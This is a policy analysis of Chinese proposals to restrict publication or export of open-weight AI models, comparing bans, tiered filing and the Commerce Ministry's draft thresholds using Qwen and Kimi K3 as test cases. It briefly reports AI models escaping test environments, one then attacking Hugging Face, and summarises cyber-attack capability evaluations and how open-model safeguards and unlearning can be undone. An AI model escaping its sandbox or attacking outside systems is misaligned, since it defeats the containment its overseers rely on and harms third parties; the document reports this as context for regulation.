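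The ability to find flaws also helps the people who fix them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. Cheng Yu (2026) reports in *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* that GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, helped to analyse and contain the incident. The article appeared in the state-run *China Daily*, which has an incentive to praise Chinese models, but the example is still a problem for Huang because a model that helps defenders understand an attack is likely to meet the criterion for a ban.

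Zhipu's next release, GLM-5.3, suggests a way to keep more of the benefit. Ding and Anderson report that the company warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the delayed weights. This gave the organisations a chance to fix the flaws before attackers got the same tool. Such warnings cover only flaws already found, though, and people will go on using the model to find others after release.

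Other companies have tried to make the model itself less dangerous. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This could give developers a way off Huang's list if the cyber abilities stay reduced. Outsiders have undone some "unlearning" methods with very little retraining, so a regulator would need to test what Hy4 can do after a skilled person has tried to restore those functions.

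### Who would test, and when

Jamestown's summary assigns the list to the government but doesn't identify who would test models against it. The developer knows the model best but also has the most to gain from a favourable result. A government laboratory could check the result, but the company would have to hand over unpublished weights, and the laboratory would need specialists in weapons as well as AI. For the biological and chemical criterion, the test questions and correct answers may be dangerous, which rules out a public competition or a review by the open-source community. Most likely, the developer would test first and a few approved institutions would repeat the most sensitive parts.

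None of these testers has a complete set of tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) finds little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models and lists 16 unsolved problems, from training data and evaluation to monitoring models after release. A regulator could still ban models using imperfect tests, but it would ban some safe models and allow some dangerous ones.

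The decisive test would have to come after training, because both criteria concern what a finished model can do. That timing suits a rule about publication, since only the laboratory has the weights at that point, and a delay of a few weeks loses it some market share but doesn't stop its research. A developer would still want some indication before training, because it could spend heavily on a model it meant to give away and then learn that it isn't allowed to. It could test a partly trained version, or leave dangerous material out of the training data.

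Testing a model once may not be enough. A developer who further trains an approved model on a collection of software flaws has made a new model and, if the rule is read literally, would need to check it against the list. Qwen alone has far too many derivatives to examine one by one. A sensible version of the rule would test the original model for what others could easily turn it into, and require separate tests only for derivatives built for biology, chemistry or hacking. Jamestown's summary does not say whether Huang makes this distinction.

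### A ban or a permit to publish

Huang's proposal is a ban, which applies whatever precautions a developer has taken. Under a permit, an official would decide about each model separately.

A ban on a class of models treats competitors alike and gives officials little room for favouritism. Companies also know in advance what they may release, provided that they can tell which models are in the class. With a criterion as vague as "could be used", they can't. Careful companies would ask the regulator before every important release, and its answers would turn the ban into an informal permit system, without the deadlines and written reasons that a permit procedure like the one in the CASS model law would provide. Careless companies would publish without asking, and any objection would come after the weights were out.

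A regulator can attach conditions to a permit. It could approve publication once the developer had warned the owners of vulnerable software, given security researchers early access, or removed hazardous material from the training data and retrained the model. But withdrawing a permit would not recall the copies, so the regulator's only real decision would come before release, and it might refuse most applications out of caution. Huang's blunt approach makes some sense for the worst cases. If publishing a model would give many people a workable route to a biological weapon, the state's conditions on the release would not bind the people who downloaded it.

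The two can also work together. The Commerce Ministry's October 2026 draft catalogue of controlled technology exports contains 14 prohibitions and 26 items that need a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that some companies have used a lighter registration procedure for open releases. The American government also considered limits on specific classes of models. *Policy Approaches*, from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, includes restricting the wide availability of weights among its options.

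A scheme for China could keep a ban on releasing the weights of models that give serious help with biological and chemical weapons, since few legitimate users would need those weights. It could require permits for models with strong hacking ability, which many legitimate users would need. Both categories would need regular revision, because an ability that is rare and dangerous in 2026 may be common two years later. Keeping the ban would then hold back Chinese developers without making anyone safer.

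### Who needs to hold the weights

The strongest Chinese argument against a ban rests on national security, which is also Huang's concern. In Jamestown's account, Zhang and Xu say that when an important institution uses a foreign closed model, its data leaves the country, nobody can inspect the system, and the owner can cut off access at any time. They say a Chinese closed model solves the first two problems but not the third. Jamestown adds that the government, banks and the armed forces can run a model entirely offline and train it on classified data only if they have the weights. Gu Lingyun, an AI scholar at Peking University, told a roundtable at the Supreme People's Court in May 2026 that open weights were "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

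This argument supports holding weights more than publishing them. A company could deliver a model privately to a ministry or a state bank under a contract that forbade further copying, and the recipient could still run it offline. Huang's ban, as Jamestown words it, would not prevent that. The list would even protect the state's advantage if the model were good at finding flaws in foreign software.

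Private delivery would do much less for everybody else. Lv (2026), in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, explains that published weights let users run models on their own infrastructure, which may cut costs. A small hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and a university can examine a model it could never afford to train. The official open-source AI community has more than 11 million users and hosts over 70,000 models, according to 中国电子报 (2026), a trade newspaper. The newspaper lists drug development, government services and manufacturing among the fields that now use open models. Drug chemists need abilities close to those on Huang's list, and few companies would sign a confidential contract with every chemistry laboratory.

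Developers also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said in 2025 that a Chinese company has to publish its weights to reach American customers, because "people just don't accept your API". Even so, Chinese companies already withhold some models without any ban. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba published the weights of a flagship Qwen model in August 2026, then announced the latest edition without publishing its weights.

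Jamestown doesn't record Huang's answer to any of these objections. The form of the proposal partly answers them, since a negative list leaves every other model unrestricted, and a short list would not affect most users. Zhang and Xu's own answer is tiering, which lets them defend openness in general without defending every release. Official policy supports both positions for now. The outline of China's current five-year plan promises to build up the open-source system, while Graham Webster writes in Tech Policy Press that the government backs both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

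A ban would also bind only developers in China. If a foreign company published an equally capable model, Chinese criminals could download it, and Chinese hospitals and drug companies might come to depend on it, though its owner couldn't cut them off. The ban would therefore do the most good while Chinese laboratories were publishing the most dangerous open models, but China would also lose the most influence abroad by imposing it then.

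## Chen Bing's three tiers and the Commerce Ministry talks

Huang Li's list would affect only the most dangerous models. In May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a scheme covering all open-source technology. It would require a simple filing for ordinary releases, apply export controls to advanced ones and allow almost no release of the most sensitive. Within weeks the Ministry of Commerce was talking with leading AI companies about limiting foreign access, and in October it published draft export rules with numerical thresholds. The draft uses the legal tool that Chen's scheme would need, but it is much less strict on open-source releases.

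Chen spoke at a roundtable convened by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. The court hears appeals in patent cases and other technical disputes and has no say over export controls, so its invitation is not a sign of government approval. Jamestown Foundation summarises Chen's proposal in three parts:

- Basic and general-purpose open-source technology would go through regulatory filing.
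- Strategic and frontier open-source technology would need a security assessment and face "substantive" export controls.
- Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only in a limited way within a strictly controlled scope.

Chen's three tiers closely follow Chinese technology export law, which already classifies technologies as freely exportable, restricted or prohibited. His scheme could therefore partly rest on existing rules, whereas the CASS model law would need a new statute.

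Jamestown's summary does not explain what makes technology "frontier" or "core", or who would decide. The categories also overlap, because the strongest language models are general-purpose. A new DeepSeek model could qualify for filing because of its breadth and for export controls because of its strength. Chen presumably meant the stricter treatment to apply. "Technology" could also include training code, datasets and chip designs as well as models.

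### Filing for ordinary releases

Chinese law has two kinds of filing that Chen's scheme might extend. The Interim Measures require companies that offer influential AI services to the public in China to file, but on Zhu Yue's reading a laboratory that only uploads weights does not have to. Under trade law, companies may export most technology freely and need only register the contract with the commerce authorities. The contract is valid even if they don't register it.

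Either way, filing would be a new duty for developers who only publish weights, so even Chen's lightest tier is stricter than current law. Filing one form for each new Qwen model would be little work for Alibaba, but requiring a filing for every derivative that other people make from it would burden hobbyists and give the regulator very little information.

Filing after upload would give the regulator a useful register of models, but only filing beforehand would let it notice that a company had put a frontier model in the wrong category and object before release. Jamestown doesn't report which Chen prefers.

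### Export licences for frontier technology

The obvious tool for Chen's frontier category is the *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, which the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology maintain. Unlike the safety frameworks, it is binding. The two ministries cited the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology imports and exports as the legal basis for their July 2025 revision. Beijing has used the catalogue in disputes with Washington. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

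A company that wants to export a restricted technology goes through two rounds of approval under those regulations:

1. It applies to the commerce authorities, which review the technology with the science authorities and decide within 30 working days. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent. Only then may the company hold substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer and sign a contract.
2. It submits the signed contract, and the authorities have 15 working days to grant or refuse a licence. The contract takes effect when they issue the licence.

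This works when a company sells a battery process to a carmaker, but it fits open weights badly because the developer offers everyone the same standard licence instead of negotiating with a buyer.

Under the 2025 notice, technology with both civilian and military uses falls under separate export controls on dual-use items. A December 2025 guide from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, compares the two kinds of licence. Applicants for a dual-use licence must show who will receive the item and what they will use it for. No developer could do that for a file that anyone may download. If officials classed an open model with strong hacking ability as dual-use, they would have to waive that requirement or refuse the licence.

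Chen's other requirement for frontier technology, a security assessment, also needs adapting. The assessment under the Interim Measures applies to services and focuses on forbidden content. A version for frontier weights would have to cover dangerous abilities and take place before developers upload them. An export licence could ensure that timing, since the authorities could withhold it until they had seen the results.

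### Whether an upload is an export

The regulations define a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A Chinese company that sold its model weights to a foreign bank would clearly be exporting. Uploading them to Hugging Face, an American platform, also sends technology abroad, but without payment or a partner. The company could argue that a free upload is publication, not trade. The ministry could reply that an open-source licence gives foreigners the right to use the technology, and that licensing is an ordinary way to export it.

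The ministry has read "technology" broadly. Its October 2025 controls on rare-earth technology covered data such as design drawings, process parameters and simulation results, and applied to individual citizens as well as companies. Under that approach, a file of weights could easily count as technology, and an employee who uploaded it could be an exporter. The ministry suspended six announcements from that month, most of them on rare earths, until 10 November 2026, according to CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025). The suspension was a trade concession and did not concern the definition of technology.

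The question had little practical importance until October 2026, when the ministry proposed adding advanced AI models to the catalogue.

### Technology that would stay closed

For core technology, Chen could rely on the prohibited part of the catalogue, which allows no licences. That part bans only exports, whereas Chen would prevent open-sourcing altogether. A company could comply with an export ban by publishing its weights only on a Chinese platform, if the platform kept foreigners out and no Chinese user passed on a copy. Neither condition is realistic for a popular model.

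No existing rule clearly lets a regulator stop a private company from publishing its own model inside China. The state secrets law can cover scientific and technical information, but it depends on official classification and suits military laboratories better than start-ups. Chen's strictest category would therefore probably need new legislation or informal pressure on companies. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, writes in Tech Policy Press that the government could certainly stop companies from releasing weights "through legal or other means".

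"Limited" opening could mean giving the weights to named hospitals, banks or research institutes under contract. Anthropic similarly gave selected organisations access to Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, but kept the weights. Chen's exception would preserve the main benefit of open weights for the state, which is being able to run a model offline.

At the same roundtable, Gu Lingyun called open weights infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, but also worried about losing control of published copies. These views are compatible if sovereignty only requires Chinese institutions to have the weights of a strong model, since developers could deliver those privately. They conflict if sovereignty also requires the rest of the world to build on Chinese models, as Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei want.

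Having a model's weights may not give an institution much independence either. Zhu Guowei and Jiang Baozheng, engineers at a Chinese industrial internet institute, argued in August that open weights do not put the whole technical ecosystem under Chinese control, since very large models also depend on chips, memory and networks. They cited Moonshot, which had to stop taking new subscribers in July when demand for Kimi K3 neared the limits of its computing clusters. A ministry that downloaded the model would need much of the same hardware to run it.

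In late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. Jamestown treats this as a sign that the idea is gaining support, which is reasonable because a CCTV account is unlikely to promote an idea that the leadership has rejected. But such accounts also test ideas publicly before officials have settled on them. Jamestown does not report which models Yuyuan Tantian would restrict or whether it mentioned Chen.

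### The Commerce Ministry's talks

The ministry's own plans became public on 7 July, when Reuters reported that it had spent a month meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended. Three people familiar with the discussions described them anonymously. The fullest version of the story is The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*.

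The participants discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including some that companies had not yet released. According to one of the three people, officials also discussed placing new restrictions on who may fund AI start-ups and making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The scope was undecided, and two people said the limits might apply only to future models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes options as far-reaching as a ban on public release.

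Later in July the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting chip companies. The proposals covered AI models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) noted that nobody had published a regulation, and that the tiers being discussed came from one unofficial proposal at a scholars' roundtable, evidently Chen's. Some readers had apparently conflated that proposal with the ministry's private talks, though none of the reports shows that officials were working from it.

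The talks were part of a wider effort to keep AI technology in Chinese hands. In June, Beijing had tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, data and technology. Authorities were also investigating Manus, a start-up that had moved abroad, and several others for possible export control breaches, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

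### The October draft

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published a draft revision of the catalogue in Announcement 48 of 2026. It would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that officials described the revision as routine management of technology trade, not aimed at any particular country. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), called it "more than routine maintenance". The draft includes frontier AI models for the first time, which supports his view.

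The draft would restrict exports of core technology, including weights and source code, for models above certain thresholds. Shivam lists three of them:

- the developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- the model ranks among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards.

News reports disagree about how these criteria combine. In Shivam's account, models trained on important Chinese data form one group and models above the technical thresholds form another. The Straits Times describes a restriction on models that both were trained on "important data" and have at least two trillion parameters, or that rank in the top ten. Chinese regulators define important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. If a model must meet both the data and parameter conditions,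 a laboratory could train a huge model on ordinary web pages and stay outside that part of the rule.

The thresholds will also become outdated at different speeds. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters, so two trillion may soon be ordinary. The top ten will always include ten models, however strong they become, and a model could leave the restricted group because foreign competitors had overtaken it.

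The comment period ran until 15 November. Until the ministries adopt a final version, no exporter needs a licence because of these thresholds. But the announcement also included a rule, effective at once, that exporters must register any export of the 40 technologies beforehand, even if the deal was already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions, and thinks Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license.

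Registration applies to four kinds of transaction: assigning ownership of the technology abroad, licensing it abroad, putting its owner under foreign control, and anything else the ministry specifies later. An open-source licence plausibly counts as licensing abroad, though the ministry's wording seems designed for deals between named parties. Some companies have registered open releases, which suggests that they would rather register than risk breaking the rules.

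The proposed permanent rules suggest that the ministry apparently counts some open-source releases as exports. The rules would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, but they offer streamlined procedures for exports involving open-source AI. One such procedure is automatic licensing, in which the authority normally approves any complete application. This licence would be unnecessary if open-source releases were never exports.

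The public-domain exception could be hard to apply. A developer would need a licence for the first upload, because the model is not yet public, but not for later uploads of the same weights. A laboratory might therefore publish on ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and copy the weights to Hugging Face a day later under the exception. The ministry could prevent this by treating the first publication as an export wherever the server is, since people abroad can download from either platform.

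The rules for other ways of reaching foreign customers would depend mostly on who controls the weights. Running a covered model on overseas infrastructure would count as an export, so a Chinese developer that put its model on an American cloud service would need a licence. If the Chinese provider owned the overseas infrastructure, it might get an automatic licence. If foreign customers used the model through an API, app or website, the controls would not apply, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports.

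The draft is stricter than Chen's scheme about foreign transfers in general but more lenient about open source. Chen wanted "substantive" controls on frontier open-source technology, while the ministry proposes to approve at least some of it automatically. Even with automatic approval, the government would learn of a strong model before its release, and it could later end the automatic treatment without writing a new law.

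### Keeping technology at home, or away from criminals

A government limits foreign access to AI models to keep a technical or military advantage, so the recipient's location matters. Limits on misuse are meant to prevent harm and depend on what the recipient could do with the model. A model can be valuable without being dangerous, and some people who might misuse a model live in China.

| Case | Limit on foreign access | Limit on misuse |
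|---|---|---|
| A criminal in China downloads a model that is good at hacking | No effect | The main target |
| A foreign hospital runs a strong but harmless model on its own computers | Needs a licence | No restriction |
| A foreign customer uses a strong model through a Chinese company's API | Could be barred, but the October draft allows it | Acceptable if the company monitors use |
| A developer publishes a small model that specialises in finding software flaws | No effect if the threshold depends on size or general rank | Restricted |

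Most of what Reuters reported about the July talks concerns foreign access. Rules on theft, foreign investors and relocating start-ups would do little to stop someone from making a weapon. In October a Commerce Ministry spokesperson instead cited the risk that non-state actors or malicious entities would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, and spoke of keeping AI under human control.

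The thresholds do not match the misuse rationale very well. Parameter counts and computing power are rough guides to danger at best, and popularity is hardly a guide at all. The Straits Times reports that the top-ten rankings would include performance, usage and safety. If that is right, a model could need an export licence for being unusually safe, which makes sense only if the government wants to keep valuable technology at home. The exemption for APIs fits the misuse rationale better, because the company can still cut off an attacker while earning money from other users.

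Fear of American AI probably contributed to both purposes. Two of the people who spoke to Reuters said that Chinese authorities feared the United States could use Mythos to find and exploit flaws in Chinese software. Restricting Chinese models would not remove that danger. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, argued instead that China should develop an equivalent of Mythos. If it did, the government would have reason not to publish the weights, because doing so would put China's own systems at risk and give the tool to rivals that lacked one.

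It is hard to restrict AI models by nationality. In June the United States ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Developers cannot switch off open weights after release, so limiting foreign access means limiting publication, which also denies the model to Chinese hospitals and universities.

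The two purposes are therefore hard to tell apart in practice, because a Chinese developer would receive the same order in either case. The difference would show in which models the government chose. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, expects Beijing to face the fact that "some models will eventually become dangerous". A rule based on this concern would need tests for dangerous capabilities. CNAS warns that without reliable tests, a model that passes under a badly drawn threshold would still spread around the world.

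### What Xi said in Shanghai

On 17 July, ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In Webster's translation, he said that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Several newspapers and commentators took this as a promise that China would keep its models open. Others noticed that the speech also addressed risk. The first of Xi's four views on international AI development was about openness, and the second was about awareness of risk, security and controllability. He ended by calling for better measures against loss of control.

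The phrase about open source is also vaguer in Chinese. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), explains that Xi used the slogan 开源开放, "open source and openness". It dates from China's 2017 AI plan, years before the debate over releasing language model weights, and state media have used it for cloud computing, datasets and chip architecture. China could therefore keep Xi's promise by sharing research and smaller models, even if a company withheld its best model. CNAS's English quotation stops at "open-source", so it sounds like a more specific commitment.

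ASPI predicts that some Chinese models will close and others will stay open, partly for commercial reasons. Staff at Moonshot told the article's author in May that their researchers preferred open releases, while the marketing team wanted closed ones for their stronger revenue. In a statement, the chair of a high-level meeting at the conference called an open-source ecosystem important but asked governments to respect companies' independent choices. A year earlier, Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie had written in *People's Daily* that the industry should use open and closed source together, as "two legs", to develop the ecosystem and safeguard national security.

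Alibaba's behaviour fits this mixed picture, though it is hard to know how much the speech influenced it. The company did not release the weights of Qwen 3.7, but two days after Xi spoke it announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open. ASPI thinks the speech was the likely cause. Alibaba later announced a newer edition without publishing its weights, so any pressure to be open was weak or short-lived. Webster attributes an earlier closed release to business strategy, because Alibaba wants customers to use its models on its large cloud service.

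Webster thinks Beijing has not yet settled the balance between openness and control. He expects officials to curb open releases only when they see security risks that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits and that they cannot reduce in other ways. He doubts that fear of dissidents will be the trigger, since China monitors its internet closely and the strongest models need expensive hardware. Hacking is a more likely trigger, but attackers also need skill and computing power, and China already considers itself vulnerable to American spies. A demonstration that a model could help make a new pathogen might alarm leaders more. Even then, they could require developers to remove dangerous training data instead of banning publication.

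Chinese officials may also feel they can wait because they expect new dangers to appear in the United States first. According to what Webster calls the Silicon Valley consensus, leading open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the best American ones. Waiting is risky because the gap may be too small to give officials time to respond. It works least well for open-weight models, because those that Chinese companies have already published would stay in circulation after a warning.

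Jamestown, by contrast, concludes that Beijing is "converging" on tiers. It describes a system in which basic capabilities are released freely, frontier ones undergo security review and the most sensitive are limited to domestic use. Chen's scheme is stricter, because it would require filing even for basic technology and would restrict the publication of core technology inside China too. As evidence, Jamestown cites several scholars' writings, Chen's proposal, the CCTV account and the ministry's talks. Its conclusion is more careful than its summary and concedes that the system is still at the stage of discussion among legal scholars and in the Party's mouthpiece.

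The October draft appeared two months after both articles. It supports Jamestown in one respect, because the ministry proposed stricter treatment for models above a threshold. But the easier procedures for open-source exports look more like the government Webster describes, which is trying to keep both openness and control. The state planning agency's spokesman, Jiang Yi, had used similar language on 31 July, when he promised to speed up an AI law while keeping a "dynamic balance" between development and security, according to a Chinese industry bulletin. ASPI's forecast is the hardest to refute, since almost any future would include both open and closed models.

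Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw the draft as a sign of a potential shift away from open weights. He may be right about the direction, but the draft leaves the most important decision to the officials who process licences. Companies will face little more than extra paperwork if officials approve every open release automatically. But if officials start assessing a model's capabilities before approving it, China will have something close to Chen's frontier tier through an export rule, without an AI law.

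## Where each proposal would draw the line

The Commerce Ministry's October draft is the only Chinese scheme with numbers that a laboratory could check today. The others rely on a regulator's list, a comparison with rival models, or an undefined word such as "frontier". As the first column of the table shows, none of the schemes is binding yet, except for the temporary registration rule attached to the export draft.

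| Proposal and status | What triggers stricter treatment | Who decides | When | Consequence | Models below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASS model law (expert draft) | A place on the permit list, by importance and possible harm | National AI regulator | Before development | Permit | Filing within 10 working days of launch |
| Scholars' Draft (expert draft) | Use in infrastructure, effect on personal rights, or a large foundation model | The state, through its departments | After release | Registration, yearly assessment, reversed burden of proof | General duties; free open-source AI exempt at any size |
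| TC260 framework 3.0 (official guidance) | A higher place among five risk levels | Developer, perhaps with outside checks | Not fixed | Stronger safeguards | Lighter safeguards |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework (voluntary) | A yellow or red line for a dangerous ability | Developer | Before release | Staged release (yellow) or none (red) | Full weights, with documentation |
| DeepSeek policy (company rule) | Matching the best open model (L2) or the global frontier (L3) | DeepSeek | Before release | L2: tests and approval; L3: no weights without a proven safety margin | Weights may be published |
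| Huang Li's list (academic proposal) | Weights that could help make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities | Government; tester not named | Before publication | Ban on publishing weights | No restriction reported |
| Chen Bing's tiers (academic proposal) | "Frontier" or "core" technology | Not stated | Not stated | Assessment and export controls; core technology stays closed | Filing |
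| Export catalogue (official draft) | 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters or a world top-ten place | Exporter classifies, authorities license | Before export | Licence, automatic for open-source releases | Free export |

The rows for Huang and Chen are based on the Jamestown Foundation's summaries. The table omits Zhou Hui's article on open models and the articles that Zhang Linghan and Zhang Huibin co-wrote, because Jamestown reports no trigger for any of them.

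### Three test cases

This comparison uses Alibaba's Qwen-3-8b as its example of a small open model and treats it as a new release, although it came out in 2025. The model has eight billion parameters and runs on a good home computer.

The large model is Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) puts its size at 2.8 trillion parameters and its overall performance close to that of the leading closed models. According to Jamestown, K3 also ranked first on a leaderboard for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), in which developers compared the models' work without knowing which model produced it.

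In the third case, which is hypothetical, a Chinese security company downloads Kimi K3, trains it further on a collection of known software flaws and uploads the result for anyone to use for free. Such a model is called a derivative, or fine-tuned version, of the original.

### What government testers found in Kimi K3

Several of the proposals depend on what a model can do, and the British and American governments have tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it uploaded the weights.

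In one test, the testers gave each model 41 recent, known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measured how far it got towards turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

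The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

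UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in. They caution that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers had built in a path for the attacker. They also note that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run, so K3's overall cyber score is based only on the browser test and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

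An ordinary criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and the American models would find a smaller difference than the difference in their test scores. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Better safeguards from Moonshot would not have changed this for long, because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round them, as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

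In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI also planned to test K3 after the upload in the same way as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, using simulated networks and narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. K3 broke out of its environment during testing at the institute, although Ding and Anderson report that it did not try to breach other companies' websites. The joint assessment does not cover biology or chemistry.

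### How the proposals treat the three models

The DeepSeek row assumes that DeepSeek had made the models, since its policy covers nobody else.

| Proposal | Qwen-3-8b | Kimi K3 | Derivative of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASS model law | Filing, unless its use is on the list | **No answer** until the regulator writes the list | **No answer**; perhaps a separate permit |
| Scholars' Draft | Exempt | Exempt if "free"; otherwise possibly critical | Exempt if "free"; otherwise possibly critical |
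| TC260 framework | **No answer**: no published test for the levels | **No answer** | **No answer** |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI | Simplified evaluation, then publication if green | **No answer**: the measures conflict | Moonshot should test for it before releasing K3 |
| DeepSeek policy | L1: publish | Probably L2 in July 2026 | **No answer** |
| Huang Li's list | Banned on a literal reading | Banned on a literal reading; unclear on a strict one | Same as Kimi K3, or worse |
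| Chen Bing's tiers | Filing | Assessment and export controls, or no release | **No answer** |
| Export catalogue | Free export, unless it ranks in a top ten | Over the line, but already public | Over the line; probably an automatic licence |

Almost every proposal would allow the small model. The main exception is Huang's list, which, read literally, covers any model that can point out a flaw in code.

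Kimi K3 is harder to place under Huang's stricter reading, which would require proof that a model gives serious help. The browser test doesn't show whether it does, because the testers gave the model each flaw and Huang's criterion is about finding them. The simulated network test comes closer, since the model has to find the weak points itself. Regulators might disagree on whether one complete attack in ten tries is enough proof.

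The Scholars' Draft exempts "free and open-source AI". Anyone may download K3 without paying, but Tech Policy Press reports that Moonshot has sought a share of revenue from outside companies that host its models and sell access to them. A regulator could argue that a model with such a condition is not free. If that argument succeeded, K3 would lose the exemption and could become critical AI because of its size, although the draft sets no size threshold and also considers scale of use. The liability relief in the CASS model law also depends on the word "free".

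Under the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, the depth of the evaluation depends on how a release compares with the best closed model. K3 was ahead on the front-end leaderboard, which points to the most intensive evaluation. It was close behind overall by Beijing's account, which points to the standard one, and well behind on hacking, which points to the simplified one. A sensible developer would use the comparison for the dangerous ability being evaluated, here hacking, so K3 would get the simplified evaluation even though it can sometimes attack a small company unaided.

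DeepSeek's levels give a clearer answer, but it holds only until a rival publishes a stronger model. K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which UK AISI and CAISI call the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. DeepSeek's levels would therefore have put K3 at L2 or higher, which requires testing the model without its safeguards before publication.

### A derivative with more duties than the original

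The Straits Times named Kimi K3 as an example of a model over the export draft's parameter threshold, but described that threshold as applying only to models trained on "important data". ChinaTalk and the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in its *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* ("Revision of the Technology Export Catalogue, Part One", 2026), say that any one of compute, parameter count or world ranking is enough to put a model over the line. The law firm treats training on important data as a separate ground, with an exception for models in which such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and which meet several other conditions. ChinaTalk and the law firm both go through the draft entry by entry, so their reading is probably the better one. On that reading, K3 would be over the line whatever Moonshot trained it on.

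Moonshot would still need no licence for the weights it uploaded in July. The Commerce Ministry's announcement of the draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release. The security company's derivative is a previously unpublished set of weights that inherits all 2.8 trillion parameters. The body of the announcement does not mention derivatives, so read literally, it could require the security company to register its modified copy even though Moonshot would have to do nothing for the original.

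Registration would be awkward for open releases because the announcement calls for the recipient's details, the destination country, the intended use and the expected price, while an upload has no single recipient or destination and usually no price. ChinaTalk noted that the form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had completed registration for open release by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global*. Large companies can evidently manage the process, but it would be a nuisance for a hobbyist who uploads a new version every week.

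The draft also has entries based on what a technology does. In answers to journalists reproduced by IT之家, the ministry said it planned to license exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, and to prohibit exports of technology with which AI generates and varies malicious code. A copy of K3 trained on software flaws might need a licence under the first entry, whatever its size. If it also wrote working attack code, it might fall under the prohibition, where no automatic licence is available. These entries are closer to Huang's list than anything else the government has published, but they may be narrower, since Jincheng Tongda & Neal link the prohibited uses to sensitive targets such as critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems.

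Someone who retrains K3 can publish just an adapter, as developers often do, rather than a complete model. An adapter is a small file of changes that users combine with the original weights. It might contain well under 1% of the original's parameters, so it would fall below a two-trillion-parameter threshold, but users would get the same model as they would from a complete release. A rule on derivatives would have to count the combined model's parameters or test what the adapter does.

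### Compute, size, users and tests

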